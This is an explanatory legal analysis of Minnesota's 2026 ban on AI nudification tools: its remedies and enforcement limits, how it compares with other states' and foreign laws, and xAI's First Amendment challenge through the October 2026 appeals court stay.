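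The law sets no standard for when a court should triple the damages. It lists tripled damages and punitive damages together, so a plaintiff can apparently receive both, although a defendant would object to being punished twice.

Punitive damages will probably be the hardest for victims to win. Minnesota's general punitive damages statute requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant deliberately disregarded the rights or safety of others. The owner of an undressing app would have trouble denying such disregard. A company whose filter missed one unusual phrase might owe the victim $50,000 if the law is read to impose strict liability, but no punitive damages.

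Section 325E.91 guarantees the victim no minimum sum and, unlike the 2023 civil deepfake statute, does not let her collect a civil penalty. If she cannot show much loss, her lawyers' fees may therefore exceed her damages, although the provider would have to pay reasonable fees if she won. The new law also lacks the older statute's rule that the time limit for suing starts only when the victim discovers the fake. This could hurt a woman who learns about an image years after someone made it.

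The victim also has to find out which tool made the picture. The file may not show it, and the man who used the tool may refuse to tell her. If the police have examined his phone, they may have found the app or a receipt. Otherwise she may have to sue him under another law first, or persuade the attorney general to investigate.

### Where she can sue

A Minnesota court has jurisdiction if either the plaintiff or the defendant lives in the state, and the plaintiff may file in her home county. A woman in Duluth can therefore sue a California company in her own county. The company may be able to move the case to federal court, which generally hears disputes between residents of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake. Tripled damages would put her claim above that amount.

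Even if a state law allows a lawsuit, the US Constitution requires an out-of-state defendant to have its own connection to the state. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that the plaintiff's connection is not enough. A company that sells subscriptions to Minnesotans should meet this test if one of those subscribers makes the fake. Jurisdiction is much less certain if a man in Texas makes a fake nude of a Minnesota woman with an app that has never had a Minnesota customer.

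The residence rule can also exclude victims. If a man in Minneapolis uses a California company's tool to nudify a photo of a woman in Wisconsin, and she sues the company, neither party lives in Minnesota, unless a court decides that the company "resides" there because it does business in the state. The attorney general could still seek a penalty, since the residence requirement would be hard to apply when the state is the plaintiff.

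### Where the penalty money goes

The law, as Governor Walz signed it in May 2026, sent penalties to the state's general fund. Each July 1, the amount collected in the previous year was to go to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the Department of Public Safety, for grants to organizations that help crime victims. The law listed uses for the grants, such as hotel stays for victims and competitive wages for staff, and allowed up to 5% for administration.

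Chapter 124 of the same year's laws replaced that arrangement before any provider could have owed a penalty. One section of Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4188* (2026), a long commerce bill, removed the yearly transfer and the list of uses. Penalties now go directly into the state's victims of crime account.

The change makes little difference to who benefits. Minnesota Statutes' *299A.708 Minnesota Victims of Crime Account* gives the money to the same office, still for grants to organizations that work directly with crime victims. The account also keeps the interest it earns and can receive donations. The main practical gain is that penalty money no longer has to pass through the general fund and wait until July.

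None of the penalty money is reserved for victims of nudification. A penalty for fake nudes of 80 women could pay for a domestic violence shelter in another county. To be compensated, the women would have to sue or rely on damages that the attorney general won for them. If the attorney general cannot reasonably find the people those damages are for, the money goes to a separate account for consumers under section 8.31.

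### The nine weeks in force

The law was enforceable from August 1 until October 2, 2026, when the appeals court's order put it on hold. A federal judge had declined to block it in early September, as Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported.

Neither the attorney general nor any victim appears to have sued a provider under the law in that time. The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence of how the state would use the law, because nine weeks is barely enough for one round of written questions and a deposition, and an investigation can begin without any public filing. The law also covers only claims that arose on or after August 1, so a victim would have had to learn of a new image and find a lawyer within two months.

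Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison told MPR News that there is "no First Amendment right to falsely exploit somebody's image" by making the person appear naked.

The law affected at least one large provider without a penalty case. xAI, which can disable Grok's image editing selectively, had changed Grok in Minnesota before the September ruling. This is some evidence that the threat of penalties works on a company with much to lose. It's harder to tell how the owners of dedicated nudify apps responded, because they seldom explain their actions in court.

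A limit that applies to one state has gaps. Services usually estimate a user's location from his internet connection, and he can disguise that location with cheap software. A man in Moorhead can also cross the river to Fargo, North Dakota, and use the service there. More importantly, blocking users in Minnesota does not stop a man in Iowa from uploading a photo of a woman in St. Paul.

Victims could argue that the October order does not stop them from suing in a Minnesota court. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* describes the law as on hold, but xAI's dispute is with the state, and federal court orders normally bind only the parties to the case. Few lawyers would be eager to take a victim's case before the appeal is decided.

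### Operators abroad

Critics of laws like Minnesota's often object that states can't enforce them against the worst services, because many dedicated apps have foreign or hidden owners. These owners can ignore a letter from the state, and courts in other countries generally refuse to enforce penalties owed to a foreign government.

Victims would also have trouble collecting damages from foreign operators. A 1980 British statute, for instance, bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiplied damages, so a Minnesota victim suing a British operator might do better to ask only for her actual loss.

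San Francisco's experience suggests that the objection is partly right. In August 2024 the city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, including companies in Estonia and the United Kingdom. RAINN later cited the sites' 200 million visits to Minnesota legislators. By June 2025, according to Chiu's office, ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. One American operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stop running such sites.

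Ten out of 16 is a better result than the objection would lead one to expect, and the city achieved it without a law aimed at nudification tools. Chiu used California's general law against unfair competition, which carries a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation. Minnesota's maximum is 200 times as large, so the size of the penalty may matter less than whether a government is willing to sue. But sites that go offline can return under other names, and those that block Californians keep their other customers. The $100,000 is also small for a trade worth many millions.

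Minnesota's law would give its attorney general a simpler case than Chiu had. California's unfair competition law relies on violations of other laws, so the city had to connect the sites to offenses such as making child sexual abuse material or spreading sexual deepfakes. Minnesota would only have to show that the service let someone nudify an image. If the owner failed to appear, the court could enter a default judgment and order the owner to stop offering the service in Minnesota.

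Such an order is most useful against the American companies that a foreign app depends on for advertising and payments. The state could use the advertising ban against an influencer in Minneapolis who is paid to recommend the app. Companies that knowingly help a defendant disobey an injunction can also be in contempt. But the law puts no direct duty on payment firms or domain registrars, so the state would often have to ask for their cooperation. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general urged search engines and payment companies to do more against sexual deepfakes.

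Even a company that wants to help can fail to keep nudify apps out. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI nudify apps, saying that it had repeatedly evaded Meta's review of advertisements. If Meta could not keep the advertisements off its own platforms, a state attorney general will not keep every foreign app away from Minnesotans. The state can make these apps harder to find and pay for, which should deter a teenager acting on impulse more than a man determined to make the pictures.

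## Why it is called the first US ban

News organizations and campaigners agree that Minnesota was first, but they differ on what it was first to do. CBS News said Minnesota was the first state to enact a law that "prohibits access to" nudification technology. Route Fifty called the bill both the country's first ban on nudification apps and the first attempt at one. MultiState wrote that Minnesota was the first state to ban the technology "outright". RAINN, which campaigned for the bill, said Minnesota would be the first to "take this step to prevent the creation" of the images. In August 2026 MPR News called the law the first "active ban", which was accurate until the appeals court put it on hold in October.

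Readers could take these phrases to mean that Minnesota was the first state to act against sexual deepfakes, the first to hold the companies behind them responsible, or the first to ban companies from offering the tools. The broader readings are wrong because other states already had such laws.

### Sexual deepfake laws since 2019

California had a law on sexual deepfakes more than six years before Minnesota's ban. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Depiction of individual using digital or electronic technology* (2019) on October 3, 2019. It let people sue anyone who created and intentionally disclosed a sexual deepfake of them and knew, or reasonably should have known, that they had not consented. Courts could award $1,500 to $30,000 without proof of actual losses, or up to $150,000 if the defendant acted with malice.

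Minnesota had passed a deepfake law in 2023. Texas and Virginia also had deepfake laws before Minnesota legislators took up the nudification bill, according to FOX 9's *Nudification deepfake tech could be banned in MN under new proposed bill*. By June 2026, according to MultiState, 48 states had laws on nonconsensual deepfakes, AI-generated child sexual abuse material or both.

Careful accounts make a narrower claim. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026), says that other deepfake laws "typically penalize the people who use the tools", not the tools' makers. The word "typically" is needed because California and Texas had already passed laws aimed at the makers.

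### California's law on deepfake services

In October 2025, seven months before Governor Walz signed the Minnesota bill, California extended its 2019 statute to any "deepfake pornography service", meaning a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create sexual deepfakes. David Chiu, the San Francisco city attorney who had sued 16 nudify websites in 2024, sponsored the California bill, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee.

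Under the California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), anyone who owns, operates or controls such a service counts as having created and intentionally disclosed the fakes. The statute also presumes that the owner knew the person shown had not consented, unless the owner produces that person's express written consent. A notice telling users not to make nonconsensual images is not a defense.

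A nudify app can therefore be liable in California for a picture that its customer never shares. Molly Kelley described pictures like this to the news organization The 19th, whose article Route Fifty republished. She said the man who targeted her had kept the fakes only on his computer.

A Californian victim can recover her actual losses or choose a fixed award of up to $50,000, or $250,000 if the owner acted with malice. Prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone was harmed. The statute also applies to companies that keep a nudify service running, such as web hosts. Unlike Minnesota's law, it presumes that such a company knowingly or recklessly helped if the company does not cut off the service within 30 days of receiving evidence from a victim or prosecutor.

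The California legislature declared that its provisions on nudify apps only clarified existing law. If that is correct, California had covered these apps since 2019, although courts decide for themselves what an older statute meant.

The California law is harder to apply to general-purpose tools. Sexual deepfakes are not the primary purpose of a tool like Grok, so the presumptions do not apply to its owner. The owner could still be liable for knowingly facilitating, or recklessly aiding, a user who created and disclosed a fake. But a user who shows the fake to nobody has not broken the statute, so the owner has not aided a violation.

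### Three Texas laws

Texas passed three relevant laws in 2025, each with a different approach. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 441*, which took effect on September 1, 2025, defines a "nudification application" as an AI application "primarily designed and marketed" to produce fake intimate material of recognizable people. The application's owner is liable for damages after knowingly or recklessly disregarding the lack of consent from the person shown, even if nobody shared the picture.

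The same Texas act makes it a crime for users to knowingly produce such a fake without consent. RAINN's phrase about preventing the creation of the images is too broad on its own, because Texas already punished people for creating them.

Some general-purpose services could also be liable under the Texas act, which covers any website or app owner who "recklessly facilitates" the production of a fake in exchange for payment. X limited Grok's image tools to paying users in January 2026, and a Texas woman could argue that this met the payment condition. X could answer that a subscription to a social network is not a payment for a particular picture.

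An older Texas law, *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 98B.007* (2015), shields online services from claims over the disclosure of images that someone else provided. It does not mention producing images, so it offers less protection to a company whose own model made the image.

The second act, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 581*, regulates sexual image tools without banning them. A business that offers one must check that its users are adults and ensure that anyone whose face and body the tool uses is an adult who has consented. A business is exempt if its terms prohibit such images and it takes technical steps, such as filtering, to limit them.

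Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, called Texas's HB 581 the first US law to hold a platform operator liable, which competes with Minnesota's claim to be first. The group said the act deals with deepfakes "of minors", but it covers sexual material that is *harmful to* minors, which can show an adult. Pluribus News' *Minnesota poised to ban 'nudification' apps* calls Minnesota's bill a first-in-the-nation ban but notes that Texas had required nudification apps to verify users' ages a year earlier.

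HB 581 does not clearly set a penalty amount for breaking its consent rule, although it lists that rule among those whose violation can lead to a penalty. A business can owe up to $10,000 for each day that it violates the age-check rules, and up to $250,000 more if minors get access to sexual material as a result. A business whose app checked every user's age but ignored the consent of the women in the photos might argue that it owed nothing.

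The third Texas law comes closest to banning the tool itself. Since January 1, 2026, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) has prohibited developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing illegal sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The state could therefore act against a developer or distributor before anyone had used the system to make a picture.

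However, "sole intent" is a demanding test, because an operator who adds a filter for trying on hats can say the app has another purpose. The prohibition is part of a wider AI act, and Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* describes several other bans in the act that also depend on the developer's intent. Only the attorney general can enforce this prohibition, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. If the company does not, the penalty is at most $12,000 for a violation it could have fixed and up to $200,000 for one it could not, plus more for each day the violation continues.

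### Tennessee and Utah

Tennessee had banned one class of tools even earlier. A law that took effect on July 1, 2025 made it a crime to possess, distribute or produce technology designed to create sexual material of minors, according to a table of new laws from the Tennessee Courts (2025). As filed, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 741* (2025) applied to people who act "knowingly". Possession alone is a felony punishable by one to six years in prison, according to LegiList's *SB 741* (2025).

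Someone can break the Tennessee law without making a picture, so calling Minnesota "the first state to ban the tool" is not quite right. But the Tennessee law depends on what a tool is designed for. The owner of an app for undressing adult women could argue that it was not designed to create material of minors, even if teenagers used it on their classmates.

Utah has the best competing claim to be first. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Modifications* (2026) forbids a "generation service" to distribute a fake intimate image without first getting the consent of the person shown. "Distribute" includes making the image and giving it to the user who requested it, so the act covers images that nobody else sees. It also covers general-purpose tools that let users make intimate images, if the company generates the images on its own servers.

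Utah's governor signed the act on March 24, 2026, according to the Better Utah Institute, a group that tracks the state's bills. That was about six weeks before Walz signed Minnesota's. But Utah's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, five months after Minnesota's did. If the appeals court's order is still in place then, Utah's act will be in force while Minnesota's is not.

MultiState mentions Utah only as a state that requires platforms to remove images on request. Utah's act also regulates image generators, and those rules are much closer to Minnesota's law.

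The main difference between the two is that Utah protects careful companies. A service that does not present itself as a maker of fake nudes can avoid liability by publishing and following a policy with reasonable safeguards, running a system to verify consent, and acting promptly on reports. If it blocks all intimate images, it does not need the consent system. It can keep its protection when a fake gets through if it did not know about the image beforehand and acts promptly after learning of it. Minnesota legislators considered but left out a weaker protection for companies that fixed a fault within ten days.

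Utah's approach is fairer to a company with good filters but much harder on victims. A woman who sues must give specific facts showing that the service does not qualify for protection, although the company holds most of the evidence about its safeguards. If the court dismisses her first complaint for lack of detail and her second also lacks detail, she loses the case and pays the company's legal fees for the second motion to dismiss.

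### How the laws compare

In the table, "state of mind" means what a plaintiff or prosecutor has to show about the defendant's knowledge or intent.

| Law | In force from | What it targets | Who is bound | State of mind | Cost to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee SB 741 | July 2025 | Having, making or supplying tools for sexual material of minors | Anyone | Knowing | Felony, with one to six years for possession |
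| Texas SB 441 (civil part) | September 2025 | Making or sharing fakes without consent | Nudify app owners, some paid services, payment firms | Knowledge or recklessness | Damages |
| Texas HB 581 | September 2025 | Supplying sexual image tools without age and consent checks | Businesses offering the tools | None stated | Up to $10,000 a day, and up to $250,000 more |
| Texas section 552.057 | January 2026 | Developing or supplying AI for illegal sexual deepfakes | Developers and distributors | Sole intent | Up to $200,000 per violation, plus daily sums |
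| California AB 621 | January 2026 | Making and sharing fakes without consent | Users, dedicated services and those who help them | Presumed for dedicated services | $25,000 or $50,000 per violation, plus damages |
| Minnesota HF 1606 | August 2026, on hold since October | Letting users nudify images, or doing it for them | Any provider | None stated | Up to $500,000 per access, download or use, plus damages |
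| Utah HB 276 | January 2027 | Giving users fakes without consent | Services that generate images on their own servers | None stated, but careful services are protected | Damages |

Minnesota's law is the only one in the table that covers general-purpose tools and applies even when the person depicted consents. In California, Texas and Utah, a company can lawfully make a fake nude of an adult who has properly consented. Minnesota forbids this unless using the tool requires real skill. MultiState's word "outright" therefore fits.

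Minnesota's law also covers far more of the body. California counts a person as nude only if the genitals, pubic area, anus or a woman's nipple or areola is visible. Utah relies on a similar federal definition. A picture that puts a clothed colleague in a bikini is therefore lawful under either state's rules for image tools but probably counts as nudification in Minnesota.

The difference in scope also affects dedicated apps, because many are marketed as something else. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *‘Nudification’ apps have states ‘scrambling’ to hold big tech accountable* (2026) reports that these apps are often presented as tools for swapping faces or animating photos. It describes a high school student in Radnor Township, Pennsylvania, who used Movely, an app advertised as turning still photos into videos, to make fake nudes of five girls in his class, which he then shared.

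The operator of such an app could argue in California that nudification is not the app's primary purpose, and in Texas that nobody designed and marketed it for that. Neither argument would help in Minnesota, where liability depends only on whether the service let someone nudify an image.

### Bills after Minnesota's

Pennsylvania is the clearest example of another state taking up the idea. On May 12, 2026, five days after Walz signed the Minnesota bill, Republican state senator Tracy Pennycuick announced a proposal to ban nudification apps (*Senator Pennycuick Proposes Legislation to Ban Nudification Apps*, 2026). She told the news service The Center Square, in a report carried by the Williamsport Sun-Gazette, that she did not believe such apps had "any legitimate use".

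A five-day gap is too short to show that Senator Tracy Pennycuick copied Minnesota, and her bill differs from Minnesota's law on an important point. According to Pennycuick's *Senator Pennycuick Legislation to Ban Nudification Apps Passes Committee*, it would forbid anyone to develop, operate or make available a nudification app in Pennsylvania, including through an app store.

Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, a group that investigates large technology companies, told The Center Square that Minnesota's law focuses on nudify apps and neglects the app stores. Her criticism is fair because the law's main prohibition is poorly suited to app stores. Users could find nudify apps in Google's and Apple's stores by searching for words such as "undress", and the stores often rated the apps suitable for minors.

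Pennsylvania's bill, SB 1368, moved quickly at first. FastDemocracy's *An Act prohibiting nudification applications from being offered on online application marketplaces* (2026) records its formal introduction on June 5 and its first consideration by the full Senate on June 10. It had co-sponsors from both parties. Pennsylvania requires each chamber to consider a bill on three separate days, so SB 1368 still needed two more days of consideration in the Senate before going to the House.

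The DEFIANCE Act, the main proposal in Congress on sexual deepfakes, was older than Minnesota's law and took a different approach. It would let victims sue under federal law. Route Fifty reported that by late April 2026 the Senate had passed the bill twice, but it had not reached the House floor.

The Trump administration wants federal law to override state AI laws, and Route Fifty noted that such a policy could void Minnesota's ban. A state that copied the ban would face the same risk and would have good reason to wait for the result of xAI's lawsuit.

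### Bans in Britain and the European Union

The claim to be first is limited to the United States because European governments were already working on bans before Minnesota's became law. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would criminalize creating or supplying nudification tools, whereas Minnesota's law creates no crime. During the Grok episode a month later, ministers said they would create the offence through the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament.

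In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add nudification systems to the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. The vote set the Parliament's position for negotiations with the member states and did not itself change the law. The Parliament's version would have exempted AI systems with effective measures to stop users from making the images. In that respect it was closer to Utah's act than to Minnesota's, which has no such exemption.

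Minnesota's law, enacted in May 2026, forbids the providers of both dedicated apps and general-purpose tools to let people make realistic fakes that expose an identifiable person's intimate parts. The ban applies even if that person consents and nobody shares the picture. The record supports calling it the first US state law with this scope.

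## xAI's free-speech challenge and the order blocking the law

Minnesota's ban covers more tools and more kinds of pictures than other states' laws, and xAI is challenging that breadth in court. The company sued Attorney General Keith Ellison in federal court in Minnesota on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. In *X.AI v. Ellison*, xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment right to free speech. Neither the judge who refused to block the law in September nor the appeals court that blocked it in October ruled on that argument.

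### The First Amendment tests

How closely a court examines a law on speech depends mainly on whether the law is content-based, meaning it singles out speech for what it communicates. A ban on posters about the mayor is content-based, while a ban on loudspeakers after midnight is content-neutral because it applies whatever the speaker says.

Most content-based laws face **strict scrutiny**, a test few laws survive. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would work at least as well.

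Content-neutral laws face **intermediate scrutiny**. The law must serve a substantial state interest that would be served less effectively without it. It may not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not have to be the least restrictive option.

An as-applied challenge asks a court to stop the state from using a law against particular conduct, while a facial challenge asks it to strike down the whole law. A facial challenge usually succeeds only if the law is invalid in every case. In speech cases, however, the overbreadth doctrine lets a court strike down a law that forbids a substantial amount of protected speech compared with what the state may legitimately forbid. The doctrine exists because people who fear a penalty may keep quiet even when the Constitution protects what they want to say. It also lets a challenger rely on the rights of people who are not in court.

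xAI's challenge is mainly facial. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court made such challenges harder to win by requiring courts to consider the full range of a law's applications before striking it down. The Minnesota Attorney General argues that an as-applied claim would be premature, because the state has not yet applied the law to xAI.

### Whether an image tool is speech

xAI's case begins with the claim that making pictures is speech, so a ban on a tool for making them restricts speech. One of the rulings it cites came from Minnesota. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the state's special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. The tax did not forbid any article, but it was a burden on the means of publishing.

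The state answers that the company in that case was a newspaper expressing its own views, while xAI only supplies a tool. It argues that offering Grok Imagine is conduct, which states have more freedom to regulate. The state relies on *Green v. Department of Justice* (2024), in which a federal appeals court upheld a ban on tools for breaking digital copy protection. The court compared the tools to lock picks for breaking into bookstores, reasoning that selling the picks is not speech even though the books are.

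The state also cites a 2026 ruling on computer code for 3D-printed guns. Its August brief describes that code as "not expressive". The earlier brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), says only that the plaintiff in that case had not alleged that the code was expressive. That account of the ruling helps the state less against xAI, which says its tool makes speech.

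Grok Imagine produces pictures, so the comparisons to a lock pick and a printed gun don't fit it well. If providing a tool were always conduct rather than speech, a state could ban supplying a printing press that prints cartoons of the governor.

The weaker part of xAI's claim is that the speech is its own, because the company attributes the images to its users. It may therefore have to rely on its users' rights, which the state says it cannot do. A company can usually assert other people's rights only if it has a close relationship with them and something prevents them from suing for themselves. The overbreadth doctrine relaxes that rule, but the challenger's interests must still be consistent with those of the people whose rights it asserts. The state argues that xAI's interests conflict with its users' interests, since the company forbids nudification and bans or sues people who do it.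 According to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026), Ellison repeated this argument when he asked the court to dismiss the case.

That argument works for users who undress strangers, but xAI is not defending their pictures. It is defending people who alter their own photos or make political satire. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* describes the company's rules as forbidding nude or sexualized images of real people made *without consent*. If that is accurate, xAI has no quarrel with a woman who edits her own picture. (The state cites a declaration from the company that describes a broader ban on "nudifying real persons", which would help the state.)

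Users also have less reason to sue than xAI does, because the law does not penalize them for making a picture. A court is therefore likely to let the company raise at least some of these objections, even if it decides that Grok's pictures are not xAI's own speech.

### Whether the law turns on content

xAI argues that the law is content-based because a picture's legality depends on what it shows. A user may have Grok soften the light in a photo or put a dramatic landscape behind the person, but may not have it realistically expose one of the listed body parts.

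The state replies that the law regulates a tool's function, specifically whether it can nudify. It adds that the legislature's purpose was to prevent harm, and cites rulings that treated restrictions on nude dancing as content-neutral because they were meant to reduce crime and other side effects of the clubs. It also points out that the law does not distinguish by who is depicted, for example by banning fake nudes of politicians but allowing those of pop stars.

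These are the state's weakest arguments. A court can't tell whether a tool has broken the law without looking at what its pictures show. The Supreme Court held in 2022 that a rule can be content-neutral even if an official has to read a sign to apply it, but the rule in that case depended on whether a sign advertised something at another location, regardless of the sign's subject. The Minnesota law depends on the subject of the picture.

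The law's purpose is also unlikely to save it from strict scrutiny. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a law whose text is content-based faces strict scrutiny however good the government's motive. A fake nude harms the woman because of what it shows, whereas crime near a strip club is separate from what a dancer expresses. The law treats politicians and pop stars alike, so it does not favor one viewpoint, but it can still single out a subject.

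The state has a better argument based on the technical skill exemption. Of two identical fakes, one made with an automatic tool can be illegal while one painted by hand is legal, so the law is partly about the tool. But the law prohibits the automatic tool's picture only if it has the forbidden content, and xAI needs to show only that content is one of the conditions.

Attorney General Ellison's office has described the law in terms of content. Its press release *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) calls it a law "banning the publication of AI-nudified images". That description is inaccurate, because a provider can break the law without publishing anything, and a press release does not bind the office in court. It still shows how hard it is to explain the ban without mentioning the images.

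### How much protected speech the law covers

xAI says the ban covers far more than fake nudes of people who never agreed to them. It objects to the inclusion of swimwear, and to the lack of exceptions for consent or for political, medical and artistic pictures. Its examples include altered images of politicians in a reflecting pool and a boxing ring. The Next Web quotes xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, telling the judge at a hearing in August that "the state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves."

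The state disputes some of these examples but mainly argues that xAI has not proved enough for a court to strike down the whole law. It says the First Amendment does not protect many of the pictures the law covers, including child sexual abuse material, obscenity and "revenge porn". xAI has supplied examples of lawful pictures but no estimate of how common they are, and its own enforcement figures suggest a great deal of abuse. Since *Moody*, several federal appeals courts have rejected facial challenges at this early stage for lack of proof. The Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota, did so on August 12, two days before the state filed its brief.

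This is the strongest part of the state's case, although some of its evidence is irrelevant. The state criticizes xAI for not showing how often people use Grok to make things like coloring pages, but the ban does not apply to those. Whether the ban is too broad depends on how many of the pictures it forbids are protected by the Constitution, and neither side has measured that. At the hearing, the state said that about 95% of deepfakes are sexually explicit and nonconsensual. That figure does not settle the question, because Minnesota's definition also covers pictures without nudity.

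The state also overstates how much of this material is unprotected. It cites *State v. Casillas* (2020) on "revenge porn," but in that case the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's revenge-porn law under strict scrutiny. The court relied on limits in that law, such as the requirements that the image was shared intentionally and without the consent of the person shown. Section 325E.91 has neither requirement.

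The state has a stronger case when the images depict children. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the First Amendment protects computer-generated sexual images that involve no real child and are not obscene, but the Minnesota law covers only identifiable people. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had distributed a sexual picture in which he had put a real girl's face on an adult's body. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that no less restrictive rule would have protected her.

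The outcome may depend on pictures of adults edited to show them in bikinis without their consent. Such pictures are seldom obscene and are not nudes, so they do not clearly belong to any unprotected category. X's users had Grok make very large numbers of them, so if the First Amendment protects them, the ban forbids a great deal of protected speech. If a court decides that the state may forbid realistic, nonconsensual pictures of this kind, xAI's challenge would rest mainly on satire, medical images and people's edits of their own photos, which could be too small a share of what the ban covers to justify striking down the whole law.

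### Whether a narrower law would work

xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading artificial nudes of real people without their consent. The state treats this as an admission that its interest is compelling. The concession is narrower than the law in several ways, because it concerns nudes, the spread of images, and lack of consent. Judge Donovan Frank, who heard the case in the district court, read it more generously. He wrote that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the *generation* of photorealistic sexualized images.

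xAI argues that other laws already serve this interest, including Minnesota's 2023 deepfake statutes and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. The state compares relying on those laws to putting out buckets in a flooding room without stopping the leak. Janine Kimble, an assistant attorney general, told Judge Frank that under those laws someone must first see a picture, report it and locate it, and the user must be within a court's reach.

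The state has the stronger argument, because strict scrutiny requires an alternative to be as effective as the law, and laws on sharing the images do not prevent people from making them.

The state's comparison to *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) is less helpful than it appears. In that case, the Supreme Court let copyright owners sue companies that distributed file-sharing software, partly because the owners could not realistically sue every user. But the Court made those companies liable for encouraging people to break the law, and a provider can be liable under the Minnesota law without any such encouragement.

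xAI also has better alternatives to offer than the laws already in force. At the hearing Dunn suggested that Minnesota could focus on consent and distribution, or add a safe harbor for platforms that act in good faith. A safe harbor would still prevent many images from being made, since a company would need working filters to qualify. Utah has passed a law of this kind. The state could reply that a safe harbor removes the incentive to fix the last few gaps, but it would have to show that this makes a real difference.

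The original bill's shorter list of body parts is a stronger alternative than a consent exception, because it would not have covered most swimwear images, while a company can't easily check consent. The state defends the longer list by arguing that people should choose which parts of their body a picture shows. Under strict scrutiny, that defense succeeds only if this broader purpose is also compelling, which xAI has not conceded.

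### How strong xAI's case is

xAI's best argument is that the law is content-based, because a court can decide it from the text and recent Supreme Court rulings favor the company. Its argument for a narrower law is nearly as good, provided that it relies on rules that also prevent images from being made. The claim that the law covers too much protected speech is plausible but needs evidence that xAI has not supplied. The company's claim to be speaking through Grok is the most doubtful of all, though it can probably do without it.

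xAI could therefore win most of these arguments and still fail to strike down the law. Even under strict scrutiny, *Moody* requires a court to compare the law's invalid uses with its valid ones. If the valid uses dominate, the court should leave the law standing and let xAI or someone else challenge its use against, say, a satirical picture.

Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* supports the aim of stopping these images but calls the law "obviously unconstitutional" and says it "pretty clearly cannot survive strict scrutiny". That may be right for swimwear and for pictures people make of themselves, but it is too sweeping for fake nudes made without consent, because the Minnesota Supreme Court and the Eighth Circuit have both upheld laws on sexual images of real people under strict scrutiny.

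### The Justice Department's support for xAI

On August 18, the day before the hearing, the US Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a document that lets it give its views without joining a case. The department said it shared Minnesota's goal but objected to how the state had written the law.

According to The Next Web, the department contrasted the ban with federal laws on the same harms. Federal law requires a person to have acted knowingly, makes an exception for matters of public concern, and applies to images of adults only if the adults did not consent. The department said the Minnesota law has none of these limits and could, for example, cover an AI-generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law would not.

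The department also warned that strict state rules could slow the AI industry. It cited executive orders from President Trump that call for a single national standard instead of "50 discordant state ones".

The comparison with federal law helps xAI somewhat, because it shows that a legislature can write a narrower law on sexual deepfakes. But the TAKE IT DOWN Act forbids *publishing* such images, so it does not show that a law against making them would be as effective with the same limits. A state law is also not unconstitutional merely because it goes further than a federal one. The department's concern about the industry has even less legal weight, since a president cannot override a state law by executive order, though Congress could override it by passing a law.

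Gizmodo noted that the Justice Department did not explicitly ask the judge for an injunction. The department went further when xAI challenged a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, asking to join that case as a party and making its own constitutional claim.

### Why the district court refused to block the law

xAI twice asked Judge Frank to stop enforcement before he could decide the case, and then asked him to stop it during the appeal. He refused each time.

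| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 7 | Governor Walz signs the law |
| July 27 | xAI sues |
| July 29 | xAI asks for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction |
| July 31 | Judge Frank denies the temporary order |
| August 1 | The law takes effect |
| August 19 | The judge hears arguments on the injunction, and the state asks him to dismiss the case |
| September 4 | The judge denies the preliminary injunction, and xAI appeals |
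| By September 9 | The judge refuses to block the law during the appeal |
| October 2 | The Eighth Circuit blocks enforcement during the appeal |

A temporary restraining order usually lasts for days, while a preliminary injunction can last until the end of a case. For either one, a court considers whether the challenger is likely to win and whether it would suffer irreparable harm (harm that money cannot repair later). It also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest. Judge Frank based his decisions on harm and the public interest. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a lawyer's record of the case, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win in his September ruling.

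The judge thought xAI had waited too long to claim an emergency. The July 31 *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota notes that the company filed its motion nearly three months after Walz signed the law and only three days before it took effect. The judge had asked the two sides to agree on a way to keep things as they were until he could hold a hearing, but they could not.

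The state showed that a faster challenge was possible. Minnesota's ban on prediction markets was due to take effect on the same day as the nudification law, and Walz signed it only on May 26. Opponents had filed three lawsuits against the prediction-market ban by June 3, one of them before he signed it. A court ruled on their requests on July 27, the day xAI filed its complaint.

In his September ruling, Judge Frank wrote that xAI would have acted sooner "if xAI genuinely feared irreparable harm". He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, which had passed the law almost unanimously to prevent a harm that nobody disputed. According to Law360, he reached that conclusion "without hesitation".

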